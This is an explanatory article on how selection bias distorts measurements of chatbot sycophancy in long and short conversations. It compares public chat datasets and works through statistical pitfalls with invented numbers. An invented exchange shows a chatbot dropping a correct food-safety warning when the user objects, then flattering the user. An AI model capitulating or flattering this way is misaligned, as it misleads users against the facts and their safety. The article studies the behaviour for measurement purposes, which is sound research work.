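# Selection bias in which real chatbot conversations become long

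## How long are real chatbot conversations, and why does it matter who keeps going?

Most conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini end after one question and one answer, but a small number run to dozens or even hundreds of messages. Companies keep logs of these conversations, and researchers have published several large collections of them, so people can now compare how models behave in short and long ones. Much of the interest has been in chatbots' habit of telling people what they want to hear.

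The comparison is difficult because users mostly decide when a conversation ends. They leave when they have what they need and carry on when they are enjoying the attention. After a bad answer, they may leave or stay to argue. Whatever kept them writing may also be related to how the model behaved.

Suppose models in a chat log back down under objection more often in long conversations than in short ones. Length may be the cause. Each reply builds on everything already in the conversation, so a long stretch of friendly agreement may make the next disagreement less likely. Or certain users and topics may produce both the length and the backing down, as when a person determined to win an argument writes many messages and also pushes hard from the start. The backing down may also make conversations longer, because a chatbot that flatters people gives them a reason to keep talking. All three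 explanations would produce the same correlation, but they call for different remedies. For example, telling users to start a fresh chat every ten messages would make the model firmer only if length itself causes it to back down.

### An invented exchange, and the terms it illustrates

A user asks whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat. The chatbot says no, because bacteria in the rice can leave toxins that reheating does not destroy. The user replies, "I've done it for years and never been ill." The chatbot then says that in that case the rice is probably fine, and that the user clearly knows their own kitchen.

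A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, so this exchange has two turns and four messages. The user's second message is *pushback*, a message that disputes what the model has just said. The model's second reply is a *capitulation*, in which the model abandons a position it had stated because the user objects, even though the user gives no good reason to. If the user had explained that the pot was in the fridge all night, changing the answer would have been reasonable. Capitulation and the compliment about the kitchen are both forms of *sycophancy*, the wider habit of agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts warrant.

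Researchers do not all draw the line between sycophancy and politeness in the same place. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) treat summarising the user's statements to signal understanding as a marker of sycophancy. That standard includes a good deal of ordinary politeness, so sycophancy rates from different studies may not be comparable.

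*Approval-seeking drift* is a rise in sycophancy during a conversation that is caused by the conversation itself. A user might spend ten turns asking for facts about sonnets and then paste in a sonnet of their own. The eleventh reply will probably contain more praise than the first, but if the model would have praised the poem just as warmly at the start of a new chat, there has been no drift.

A second user might get the same first answer about the rice, throw the rice away and close the window. That conversation lasts one turn. The chatbot could not have capitulated, because the user never objected. *Selection* is the process that determines which conversations continue, or which enter a dataset. *Confounding* occurs when two things are linked because a third affects both. If stubborn people write more messages and also object more, then stubbornness confounds the link between length and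 capitulation.

Three similar-sounding statements therefore need separate evidence. "Long conversations contain more capitulation" compares one group of conversations with another. "Later turns contain more capitulation" compares turns by position, and a twentieth turn exists only in conversations that got that far. "Lengthening a given conversation would produce more capitulation" is a causal claim about what would have happened if something had kept the second user talking about rice. Counting can settle the first two, but the third needs more than counting because a log holds only one ending for each conversation.

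### How long the conversations are

WildChat, the most widely used public collection, holds about a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. The average conversation has 2.52 turns, about 41% of conversations go beyond one turn, and 3.7% go beyond ten (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). LMSYS-Chat-1M is of similar size and covers 25 models, with an average of 2.0 turns per conversation (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

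The more recent *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations of two turns make up over 60% of WildChat and over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its appendix numbers every message separately, with user messages at odd positions and the model's at even ones, so a conversation of "2 turns" is one question and one answer. On that reading, the WildChat figure is close to the 59% of single-turn conversations that Zhao and colleagues imply. It would be easy to mistake these for conversations with two user messages, and the mistake would matter a good deal for capitulation, because a user can object to the model's answer only in a second message.

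Both collections are old by the standards of the field, and the evidence on whether conversations have become longer since is mixed. In a later and larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, the average has fallen to 1.61 turns, according to a table in *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). This is probably because much of the later traffic did not come from people chatting. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found huge spikes of requests built on identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which look like software calling the service. In that paper's main data, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the average number of user messages per conversation rose by about half between April and September 2024.

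Single-turn conversations are less common when the chatbot has a fixed job to do. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) measured 4,000 real conversations between customers of the bank Nubank and a support chatbot that deals with card deliveries. The median conversation had three user turns, while 24.3% had one and 10.6% had eight or more. A customer with a missing card can hardly finish in one message when the chatbot has to check details and look up the delivery, so some of this length comes from the task and is little evidence that anyone wanted to keep talking.

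Moore and colleagues collected logs at the long end of the range, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, or seven turns. The mean is about 82 messages, or 41 turns, so a minority of the conversations must be very long.

The table gives all of these in turns. The means for Bing Copilot, ThoughtTrace and the 19 users are the number of messages divided by the number of conversations, then halved.

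| Collection | Mean turns | Median turns | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.5 | 1 | 59% have one turn, 3.7% more than ten |
| WildChat, larger release (Yan and colleagues) | 1.6 | 1 | includes much automated use |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1 | over 67% have one turn |
| Bing Copilot, random conversations (Hicke and Tomlinson) | 2.3 | – | April to September 2024 |
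| Nubank card support (Alcobaça and colleagues) | – | 3 | 24.3% have one turn, 24.0% six or more |
| ThoughtTrace (Jin and colleagues) | 4.0 | 4 | paid participants |
| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | 4.6 | 2 | links that users published |
| Logs of 19 harmed users (Moore and colleagues) | 41 | 7 | donated |

Whether a conversation counts as long depends on the collection. An eleven-turn conversation would be among the longest 4% in the first WildChat release but unremarkable in the donated logs. A study that splits its data at ten turns therefore makes a different comparison in each collection.

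### Where the long conversations come from

Much of the spread in the table reflects how each dataset was collected, since every collection method is more likely to include some people and conversations than others.

To collect the WildChat dataset, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a website where programmers host demonstrations of AI models. Anyone could use them free and without an account if they agreed to let the researchers publish the transcripts. The researchers suspect that most users had some connection to IT, and they note that people shared the link on Reddit. They also think that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would have avoided on a site that required registration. Free access to a model that otherwise cost money would have appealed especially to people who had a lot to use it for.

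Hicke and Tomlinson found that the mix of tasks and subjects in WildChat looks most like that of Bing Copilot's most active users, who also send more messages per conversation. So WildChat has two unusual groups that affect its average conversation length. Software lowers the average by adding many one-turn conversations, while keen users raise it by having longer ones. Comparing short conversations with long ones therefore partly means comparing scripts with people, especially in the later data. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided the worst of this problem by using only conversations from before September 2024. They also dropped 3,099 internet addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, which removed about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the whole release.

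The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a website for comparing models. Visitors could talk to one model, to two of their choice side by side, or to two anonymous ones in a "battle", and Zheng and colleagues published regular rankings to keep up interest. Many visitors presumably came to test a model rather than to solve a problem of their own, and a test can be over in one turn. An earlier release of 33,000 conversations from the comparison mode, which records which reply users preferred, averages 1.2 turns, perhaps because people tend to stop after choosing a winner. The researchers also found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches.

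Testing also affects when different kinds of requests appear in a conversation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of evaluation sessions and reports that adversarial and sexually explicit prompts cluster near the beginning. The rates of bad replies at turn one and turn eight are therefore based on different kinds of requests, and would differ even if the model behaved the same way throughout.

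ShareChat's conversations were selected after they ended. Several chatbot companies let users turn a conversation into a public web page, and Yan and colleagues found 142,808 conversations by searching the Internet Archive for the addresses of such pages from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. A conversation could be included only if its user thought it worth showing to somebody and the archive had found the page. Average length ranges from 5.28 turns for ChatGPT to 1.41 for Perplexity, which people use much like a search engine. ShareGPT, an older collection, also depended on users choosing to share their conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) describes how they installed a browser extension to do so. ShareGPT conversations are also long, averaging 3.51 turns.

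Yan and colleagues recommend their collection for studying problems that emerge only over extended interactions. Its conversations are longer on average than those in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the collection is much smaller. They concede that people probably share what they consider appropriate or valuable, and cite the low level of toxic content as a sign of this (2.9% of user messages, against 6.05% in WildChat). Sharing could also bias estimates of how often chatbots capitulate, because users already know how a conversation turned out when they decide whether to publish it. Some people will post a ridiculous climbdown because it is funny, and others will keep quiet about an argument in which the chatbot was right all along. Nobody knows which is more common, so the rate of capitulation among shared conversations could be higher or lower than the rate among conversations at large.

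Donated logs are selected even more heavily. Moore and colleagues advertised for volunteers with a survey about whether chatbots sometimes act in ways that could cause harm. They also received logs through a support organisation for people whom chatbots had harmed emotionally, and journalists referred some participants. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusional thinking, along with those in other languages or unreadable formats. This is a sensible way to study what happens in severe cases, and they acknowledge that the sample is not representative. But selection depended on both the user's experience and the content of the log, so the average of 41 turns applies only to these 19 people. It is not an estimate for troubled users in general, let alone for all users.

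Paying people to chat also affects how long their conversations last. Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 participants through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and asked each to complete two tasks they chose themselves, with a ten-minute window for each task. Participants also wrote their private reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. The platform automatically rejected a few who finished suspiciously fast. In such a setting, hardly anyone stops after one turn, and nobody reaches turn eighty. The resulting conversations are mid-length and vary little, which makes them convenient to study, but we can learn little from them about when people stop by choice.

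### What goes wrong in recording length

Even when a log includes every user, the recorded length of a conversation can be wrong. The most common reason is that a thread (everything under one entry in the user's chat history) may contain more than one conversation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed and, in the next message, asks for a web page coded in PHP. In ThoughtTrace, where a language model sorted each user message by its relation to the one before, 12.5% of user messages were completely new requests. Excluding opening messages, which are always new requests, that is about one follow-up in six. A twelve-turn thread may therefore hold four unrelated tasks of three turns each, in which case any effect of sustained argument would have had only three turns to build up.

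People also open a new chat and continue where they left off. One user in the donated logs asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted that text into multiple conversations, improving it along the way. The logs count each of these as a new conversation. If drift depends on how much of the earlier relationship the model has in its context, the first turn of such a chat is very different from the first turn of an ordinary one.

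Another problem with WildChat is that its researchers had to reconstruct the conversations, because their system stored each request separately, together with the conversation so far. Zhao and colleagues joined 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the earlier text, the internet address and technical details of the browser. Some users' addresses changed midway, probably because their connection did, so the researchers relaxed the matching rule where necessary. Wherever a match still failed, one long conversation would have been split into two shorter ones. Longer conversations have more chances to be split, so this error should mostly reduce the number of long conversations in the data. How often it happened is unknown.

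Edits and regenerated replies are harder to see. Many chat products let users rewrite an earlier message or ask for another version of an answer, so a user who dislikes a reply can get a more agreeable one without arguing. If the log keeps only the final version, the conversation looks short and harmonious. If it keeps every version as a separate conversation, one dispute becomes several one-turn chats with similar openings. Either way, the record no longer shows the pushback or that the model changed its answer. Storage formats can also hide a last angry message that never got an answer. Such a message would be missing from the LMSYS release, which holds only complete pairs of message and reply. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* confirms that the number of user messages equals the number of replies in each of 777,453 English conversations.

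Finally, some conversations end because something external cuts them off. In the Nubank study, Alcobaça and colleagues also simulated conversations, with a language model playing the customer and a limit on the number of turns. Of the simulated conversations, 25.2% lasted exactly eight turns and none lasted longer, whereas the number of real conversations fell gradually with length. Statisticians call the eight-turn conversations *censored* because we know they lasted at least eight turns but not how long they would have continued. A message quota or a dropped connection would have the same effect in a real product, and an analyst who did not know about the limit might conclude that people lose interest after eight turns.

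A model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, creates a subtler version of the same problem. When a conversation outgrows the window, some systems drop the oldest messages, so the log may show sixty turns when the model at turn sixty was working from perhaps the last twenty. Researchers also cut conversations themselves. Zhao and colleagues split every conversation over 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) into several when they used WildChat to train a model. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* shows the distribution of conversation lengths in ShareGPT before and after a standard outlier filter. With data this skewed, such a filter removes the long conversations.

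### Why a sample of messages mostly describes long conversations

Suppose a service holds 100 conversations. Ninety have 2 messages each and ten have 50. The long ones make up 10% of the conversations but contain 500 of the 680 messages, or 74%. A researcher who samples messages at random, as is natural when labeling replies as sycophantic or not, will draw about three quarters of them from long conversations.

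If a share *p(n)* of conversations have *n* messages each, and the mean length is *m*, then those conversations contain a share *n·p(n)/m* of all messages. The average length of the conversation containing a randomly chosen message is therefore *m* plus the variance of length divided by *m*. In the example, the mean conversation has 6.8 messages, but the average message is in a conversation of about 37. This gap grows with the variance, and chatbot conversations vary a great deal in length.

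This changes the headline figure even if no model's behaviour changes. Suppose that, for whatever reason, unwarranted praise appears in 2% of the 90 replies in short conversations and 8% of the 250 replies in long ones. The rate across all 340 replies is 6.4%, but the average of the rates for each conversation is 2.6%. Both figures are correct. The first is the share of all the model's replies that contain unwarranted praise, and the second is the rate to expect in a typical conversation. A newspaper report that quoted the first as if it were the second would overstate the rate by a factor of about two and a half.

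In the published collections, long conversations also account for a disproportionate share of the turns. In the first WildChat release, the 59% of conversations with a single turn account for only about 23% of all turns, while the 3.7% that go beyond ten turns account for at least 16%, even if each is counted as only eleven turns long. The donated logs are far more extreme. Half of the 4,761 conversations have 14 messages or fewer, so that half can hold at most about 33,000 of the 391,562 messages, and the longer half must hold more than nine-tenths. Moore and colleagues report that users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, a figure that therefore very largely reflects long conversations. For their broad categories they average over participants, which keeps the most prolific writers from dominating, but each participant's long conversations may still outweigh that participant's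 shorter ones.

The same thing happens at the level of users. Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples of Bing Copilot conversations from the same months. For the first, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day, which average 2.3 turns. For the second, they picked about 250 users at each level of activity, from people active on a single day to people active on fifty or more, and kept everything those users wrote. They designed this sample to include far more heavy users than a random draw would, and its conversations average 3.0 turns.

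## How can selection alone make long conversations look more sycophantic?

A chatbot that behaves the same way from its first reply to its last can still look more sycophantic, or firmer, in long conversations than in short ones. The result depends on which users keep writing and on what the researcher counts.

The examples below use invented numbers. In most of them, the model's chance of capitulating stays constant throughout a conversation, so any trend must come from selection or the counting method. For simplicity, the examples allow a capitulation at any turn, including the first, though a real user can object only from the second turn on.

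### More turns give more chances

Suppose a model capitulates in 3% of its replies, regardless of what came before. The probability that it never capitulates in a conversation of *n* turns is 0.97^*n*, so the probability that it capitulates at least once is 1 − 0.97^*n*. That is 5.9% over two turns, 26% over ten and 70% over forty.

If a study counts a whole conversation as sycophantic because it contains one capitulation, long conversations will look worse than short ones for any model whose capitulation rate is above zero. The same arithmetic applies to people. Someone who has had fifty two-turn chats has read a hundred replies, and has a 95% chance of having seen at least one capitulation. Heavy users will therefore be more likely to say in a survey that a chatbot has wrongly backed down, even if the model is equally likely to capitulate to every user.

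In one sense, length does cause capitulation here, because a user who writes forty messages instead of two is more likely to see the model give in at some point. But there is no drift, since the model is no more likely to give in on its fortieth reply than on its first. Starting a new chat would not help, because four chats of ten turns carry the same 70% risk as one chat of forty.

The formula can serve as a benchmark, with any excess counted as drift, only if every conversation carries the same risk. If half of all conversations had no risk and the other half had a 6% risk per turn, the average would still be 3%, but only 46% of the forty-turn conversations would contain a capitulation. A researcher who expected 70% might conclude that the model becomes firmer with time.

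A better approach is to take the conversations that reach a given turn and measure the share of replies at that turn that capitulate. With a constant 3% risk, this per-turn rate is 3% at every turn, and the effect of accumulation disappears. The rate is close to what statisticians call a *hazard*, the chance that something happens at a given moment to those it could still happen to. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies methods from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, to 36,951 turns of adversarial conversation with nine models to study when a model becomes inconsistent as well as whether it does. But the per-turn rate has its own weakness, because the set of conversations at turn ten differs from the set at turn one.

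### When calm conversations end sooner

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 800 are calm and 200 are contested. After each turn, half of the calm conversations continue and 80% of the contested ones do. The model capitulates in 2% of its replies in calm conversations and 10% in contested ones, and these rates stay the same from turn to turn.

| Turn | Calm conversations left | Contested conversations left | Contested share | Capitulation rate, all conversations |
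|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 29% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 128 | 39% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 62% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 27 | 94% | 9.6% |

The capitulation rate nearly triples, although no conversation has become riskier. By turn ten almost all the calm conversations have ended, so the rate is averaged mostly over the contested ones.

In general, let *w* be a group's share of all conversations at the start, *S(t)* the fraction of the group that reaches turn *t*, and *c* its capitulation rate. The pooled rate at turn *t* is then

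rate(*t*) = Σ *w* · *S(t)* · *c* / Σ *w* · *S(t)*

where each sum runs over the groups. At turn five, for example, the calm group contributes 0.8 × 0.0625 × 0.02 to the top line and the contested group 0.2 × 0.4096 × 0.10. Dividing by the share of conversations still going, 0.132, gives 7.0%.

Demographers have long known this effect. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, used the same weighted average to show how death rates in a mixed population can mislead. In another of their examples, released prisoners return to prison at a lower rate the longer they have been out. Two groups with different constant risks would produce the same curve even if no individual settled down over time. The high-risk group returns to prison early, so the people still out are mostly low-risk.

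*Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) shows mathematically that the mix of groups can produce a trend by itself only if the mix changes along the axis that the researcher is plotting and the groups differ in the outcome. In the example, the pooled rate would stay at 3.6% if 80% of calm conversations also continued after each turn. It would also be flat if the model capitulated equally often in both groups, however quickly the calm conversations ended.

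Selection can raise the pooled rate no higher than the rate in the worst group, here 10%, because the pooled rate is an average over the groups. If the observed rate at turn ten were 15%, a change in the mix of these two groups could not explain it. This limit is less useful with real logs, because nobody knows all the relevant groups, and there may be a small one in which the model almost always gives in.

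A changing mix of conversations can even make the pooled capitulation rate rise while the rate in each group falls. Suppose the rate in both groups falls by 5% of its current value after each turn. By turn ten, the risk in every surviving conversation is 37% lower than at the start, but the pooled rate has risen from 3.6% at turn one to 5.7% at turn five and 6.0% at turn ten.

Such a reversal is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or changes direction within each group, and researchers have found it in real records of online behaviour. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, describes a study of Stack Exchange, a website where people answer each other's questions. In the pooled data, askers are more likely to accept answers written later in a session. Among sessions of equal length, however, they are less likely to accept each successive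 answer. The pooled trend appears because people who write many answers in a session write better ones from the start, and they write most of the late answers. Facebook users likewise appear to spend more time on each post as a session goes on, because slower readers stay longer, but within sessions of the same length they speed up.

The mix of users can change over months as well as over turns. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found that the average Reddit comment became shorter over the years, even though each yearly cohort of new users wrote longer comments over time after an initial drop. The average fell because later cohorts started with shorter comments. A chart of chatbot sycophancy by calendar month could mislead in the same way if the newest users ask for different things.

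Lerman's remedy is to compare positions only within sessions of equal length. In the calm and contested example, this removes the false trend completely. Among conversations that last exactly five turns, the capitulation rate is 5.2% at every turn. The remedy works here because the replies don't affect when people leave, and calm users stop early whether or not the model has just capitulated.

As in the earlier example about unwarranted praise, the overall rate also depends on the weighting. It is 3.6% if each conversation counts equally and 5.1% if each reply does. Statisticians call the underlying problem *informative cluster size*, where a cluster is any group of data points, such as the replies in a conversation or the patients in a hospital. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* distinguishes two forms. In the first, outcomes differ between small and large clusters. In the second,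 the effect of a treatment differs between them. For example, an instruction to "stand your ground" might work well in short conversations and poorly in long ones.

There is no formal test for this problem, known as informative cluster size, so *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, a case study of a medical trial called TRIGGER, recommends calculating both averages and comparing them. In TRIGGER, the two ways of weighting gave answers more than 10% apart for some outcomes, always in the same direction. The same comparison takes a few minutes with a chat log. If the averages differ, long and short conversations have different rates of sycophancy, but the difference doesn't establish whether length is the cause.

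### When users leave because of the reply

People will often leave for reasons related to the latest reply, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. A user who wants the chatbot to agree may stop as soon as it does, and another may give up because it won't. *Informative dropout* is when conversations end for reasons related to what the model did or would have done next.

A chatbot user who leaves at turn 20 may have left because of what happened in that turn. This kind of selection differs from the censoring that a fixed turn limit produces. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, any episode still running at step 20 stops there, whatever the language model was about to do.

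Suppose that the model has a 20% chance of yielding at each turn in half of all conversations, perhaps because the user is persuasive, and a 2% chance in the other half. Users leave as soon as the model yields and otherwise continue. The observed rate of yielding is 11% at turn one. By turn ten, only about 13% of the conversations in the first group are still going, compared with 83% in the second, so the observed rate has fallen to 4.5%. The model appears to yield less as conversations get longer, even though its chance of yielding stays the same within each conversation.

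This could hide a real problem. Suppose drift does occur, and the chance of yielding grows by a tenth of its current value each turn. By turn ten, that chance has more than doubled in every conversation still going, but the observed rate has fallen, as the middle column of the table shows.

| Turn | Users leave when the model yields, constant risk | Users leave when the model yields, growing risk | Half of users leave after each firm reply, constant risk |
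|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 16.6% |

The last column starts with the same two kinds of conversation, but now no users leave after the model capitulates, and half of those remaining leave each time it holds firm. Persuasive users get the model to capitulate more often, so they stay longer, and the capitulation rate rises even though the model's behavior doesn't drift. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether dissatisfied users stay or leave, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

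Vaupel and Yashin also describe how the observed rate can rise and then fall when the risk keeps rising in one group while the other group is immune. In their example of divorce, marriages can appear to go through a dangerous period after a few years, even if the vulnerable ones steadily weaken until they end. Similarly, if capitulation in a chat log peaks at turn six, someone might wrongly conclude that conversations become safer after that.

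The analysis can create this kind of dropout even when users do not leave. Many studies record the time until the *first* failure and stop counting a conversation after that. The conversations most prone to capitulation therefore drop out of the data early, as if their users had left. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* examines how this affects comparisons between two groups. If members of one group have five times the risk of otherwise similar members of the other, the observed ratio can shrink over time because the most vulnerable members leave sooner and the groups become more alike. A real reduction in the difference could produce the same curve. A leaderboard that ranks models by rate of first capitulation at turn fifteen may therefore understate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

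Comparing conversations of equal length worked for the changing mix, but it makes the bias worse here. If users leave as soon as the model yields, then every conversation that ends this way at turn five contains four firm replies followed by one in which the model yields. A researcher who selects five-turn conversations and plots the rate of yielding by turn will see 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The jump at turn five results from when these users stop, even though it looks like a sudden collapse under pressure.

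Random assignment does not remove the problem either. Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a version of the model that is firmer in its first reply and identical afterwards. Half of the users in each group are persuasive. At turn one, the ordinary version yields to 40% of persuasive users and 4% of the rest, while the firmer version yields to 10% and 1%. From turn two on, both versions yield to 40% of the remaining persuasive users and 4% of the remaining others at each turn. Users leave once the model yields to them.

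Both versions behave identically at turn two, but the observed sycophancy rate is 17.8% for the ordinary version and 21.1% for the one with the firmer first reply. The firmer reply kept more persuasive users in the conversation, and they then persuaded the chatbot. An engineer who looked only at turn two would wrongly conclude that early firmness makes the chatbot more sycophantic later.

*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes a medical case with the same structure. An operation prevents some early deaths and has no direct effect later. Because it keeps some frail patients alive through the first period, patients who had the operation die at a higher rate in the second period than those who did not. Comparing the total risk since the start, over everyone assigned to each group, remains sound. In the chatbot example, the model has yielded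 by the end of turn two in 36% of all conversations with the ordinary version and 25% of those with the firmer one, so early firmness reduces yielding overall.

Hernán (2010), in *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, turned this into a general criticism of the hazard ratio, the most common way to report such comparisons. According to the summary in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (2025), he argued that a ratio that declines over time may reflect only a built-in selection bias caused by unmeasured differences in susceptibility.

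### When an early capitulation changes the next message

Calm and contested conversations were fixed types, so a researcher could in principle sort them at the start. Pushback is harder to account for because the model's replies affect it. A user whose first objection succeeds may be satisfied and stop, or may learn that objecting works and object more. Either way, the user's next message affects both how long the conversation lasts and how the model responds.

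A *causal diagram* helps to keep track of this. It has a point for each thing that varies and an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. Here the arrows would be:

- from an early capitulation to pushback in the user's next message;
- from the user's determination, which the log does not record, to that pushback;
- from the pushback to whether the conversation continues;
- from the pushback to a later capitulation;
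- from the user's determination to a later capitulation, since determined people argue harder.

There is no arrow from continuation to later capitulation, which represents the assumption that length itself has no effect.

In this diagram, pushback causes both continuation and later capitulation, so it confounds the link between them. It also lies on the path by which an early capitulation can lead to a later one. And it is an effect of both the early capitulation and the user's determination. Statisticians call such a shared effect a *collider* because two arrows meet there.

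Suppose a researcher compares long and short conversations without accounting for whether users pushed back. At turn three of 1,000 conversations, 300 users object and 700 do not. The model gives in to 15% of the objections and has nothing to give in to in the other 700 conversations. Of the users who objected, 80% write again, compared with 40% of the others. The model gave in at turn three in 6.9% of the 520 conversations that continue, more than three times the 1.9% rate in the 480 that end. The extra length did not cause this difference, because the model gave in before the conversations grew longer. The rates differ because users who objected were more likely to keep writing.

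Controlling for pushback, by comparing only conversations in which the user's next message was of the same kind, can create a link between early and later capitulation where there was none. In a hypothetical group of 500 determined and 500 easygoing users, the model capitulates early to half of each type by chance. After a capitulation, 60% of determined users and 10% of easygoing ones push back in their next message. After a firm reply, 90% of determined users and 50% of easygoing ones do. Some turns later, the model capitulates to 20% of determined users and 4% of easygoing ones, regardless of what happened earlier.

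| User's next message | Later capitulations after an early capitulation | Later capitulations after a firm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes back | 31 of 175 (17.7%) | 50 of 350 (14.3%) |
| Does not push back | 29 of 325 (8.9%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
| All users | 60 of 500 (12.0%) | 60 of 500 (12.0%) |

Overall, giving in early makes no difference to how often the model gives in later. But it seems to raise the later rate both among users who push back and among users who don't. A researcher who controlled for pushback would therefore report that giving in once makes the model more likely to give in again.

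This happens because 150 of the 175 users who keep objecting after the chatbot gives in are determined, while the 350 who object after a firm reply include 125 easygoing users. Comparing only conversations where the user pushed back therefore compares a more determined group with a less determined one.

Controlling for pushback can also erase a real effect. Users might learn during a conversation that objecting works, object more, and so get more capitulations from the model. This would count as drift because the conversation itself causes it. But the effect runs through pushback, so it disappears from a comparison that holds pushback fixed. The false link and the erased effect may even cancel out, leading the researcher to wrongly conclude that there is no drift.

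Epidemiologists call this *time-varying confounding*, where the confounder changes over time, partly because of earlier exposure. Robins worked on the problem in the 1980s in studies of factory workers, where health affects who stays in the job and the job affects health. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes it as a "double bind". A researcher studying whether antidepressants are safe in pregnancy should account for how depressed each woman is, because that affects whether she takes the drug. But taking the drug also affects how depressed she is later, which then affects whether she keeps taking it.

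Better measurement will not solve this. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, stress that such data need special techniques even if researchers have measured every confounder accurately. An ordinary regression on chat logs would therefore give the wrong answer even with a flawless classifier for pushback. Hernán and colleagues conclude that sorting cases by a variable is safe only if the exposure neither causes that variable nor shares a cause with it, and they recommend reweighting the data when this condition fails. By that standard, sorting conversations by a topic the user chose before the model responded is much safer than sorting them by the user's reply to the model.

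### When a study keeps only the long conversations

Some researchers study only conversations above a certain length because they expect to find the problems there. This also selects on a collider, since anything that keeps people talking increases length. Unrelated causes of length can then become correlated within the sample.

Hernán and colleagues explain the idea with a hypothetical example in which a gene and smoking both cause heart disease, and people with the gene are no more or less likely to smoke. Among heart patients, those without the gene are more likely to be smokers, because something else must have caused their disease. A study of heart patients alone would therefore find that those with the gene are less likely to smoke.

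Suppose that in 1,000 chatbot conversations, half the tasks are complicated and, independently, half the opening replies flatter the user, so there are 250 conversations of each combination. Suppose also that either a complicated task or flattery can be enough to make a user stay. Ten turns are reached by 50 conversations with only a complicated task, 50 with only flattery, 60 with both, and 5 with neither. Across all 1,000 conversations, the model flatters half the users whether their tasks are simple or complicated. But among the conversations that reach ten turns, 91% of those about simple tasks began with flattery (50 of 55), compared with 55% of those about complicated tasks (60 of 110). Someone who studied only these long conversations would wrongly conclude that the model is more likely to flatter users with simple tasks.

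Hernán and colleagues identify an exception to this bias. Two causes remain unlinked among the survivors if their effects on the chance of survival multiply. In a conversation, that could happen if people leave for either of two unrelated reasons. They may finish the task, which takes longer when it is complicated, or they may get bored, which takes longer when the chatbot flatters them. A conversation continues only while neither has happened, so its chance of continuing is the chance that the task is unfinished multiplied by the chance that the person is not yet bored.

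With different numbers, the false link between flattery and task complexity disappears among long conversations. Suppose that 4% of conversations with a simple task and no flattery reach ten turns, that a complicated task multiplies this rate by five, and that flattery multiplies it by three. The long conversations then include 10 with neither, 50 with only a complicated task, 30 with only flattery and 150 with both. Of these, 75% began with flattery, whether the task was simple or complicated. A false link remains among the short conversations, where 48% of those about simple tasks and 33% of those about complicated ones began with flattery.

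The bias depends on how people decide to stop. If any one good reason is enough to keep them writing, those reasons will look like substitutes in long conversations. If people stay only when several conditions hold, the conditions may look more closely linked than they are. If people leave as soon as any one of several unrelated things prompts them to, the long conversations may not be distorted. Logs rarely record why anyone stopped, so it is hard to know which case applies.

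Even when selection creates no spurious associations, a study of long conversations may measure a different effect from the one its readers expect. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) distinguishes a treatment's effect on the whole population from its effect on the people in the sample. It adds a third quantity for cases where the treatment also influences who enters the sample. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer and tracks how often it capitulates in conversations of ten turns or more. The warmer model may capitulate more to the same users, and it may also keep different users talking until turn ten. The change in the capitulation rate would combine both effects. The company may want to know that total, but it does not show how much the model's behaviour towards any particular person would change.

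### Which comparisons go wrong, and in which direction

The direction in the last column is the error that would appear if the model's behaviour did not depend on length.

| Source of the error | Comparison it distorts | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| More turns give more chances | Share of short and long conversations with at least one capitulation | Long conversations look worse |
| Conversations prone to capitulation continue more often | Per-turn rate at early and late turns | Later turns look worse; better if the prone conversations end sooner |
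| Users leave once the model yields | Per-turn rate at early and late turns | Later turns look better, which can hide drift |
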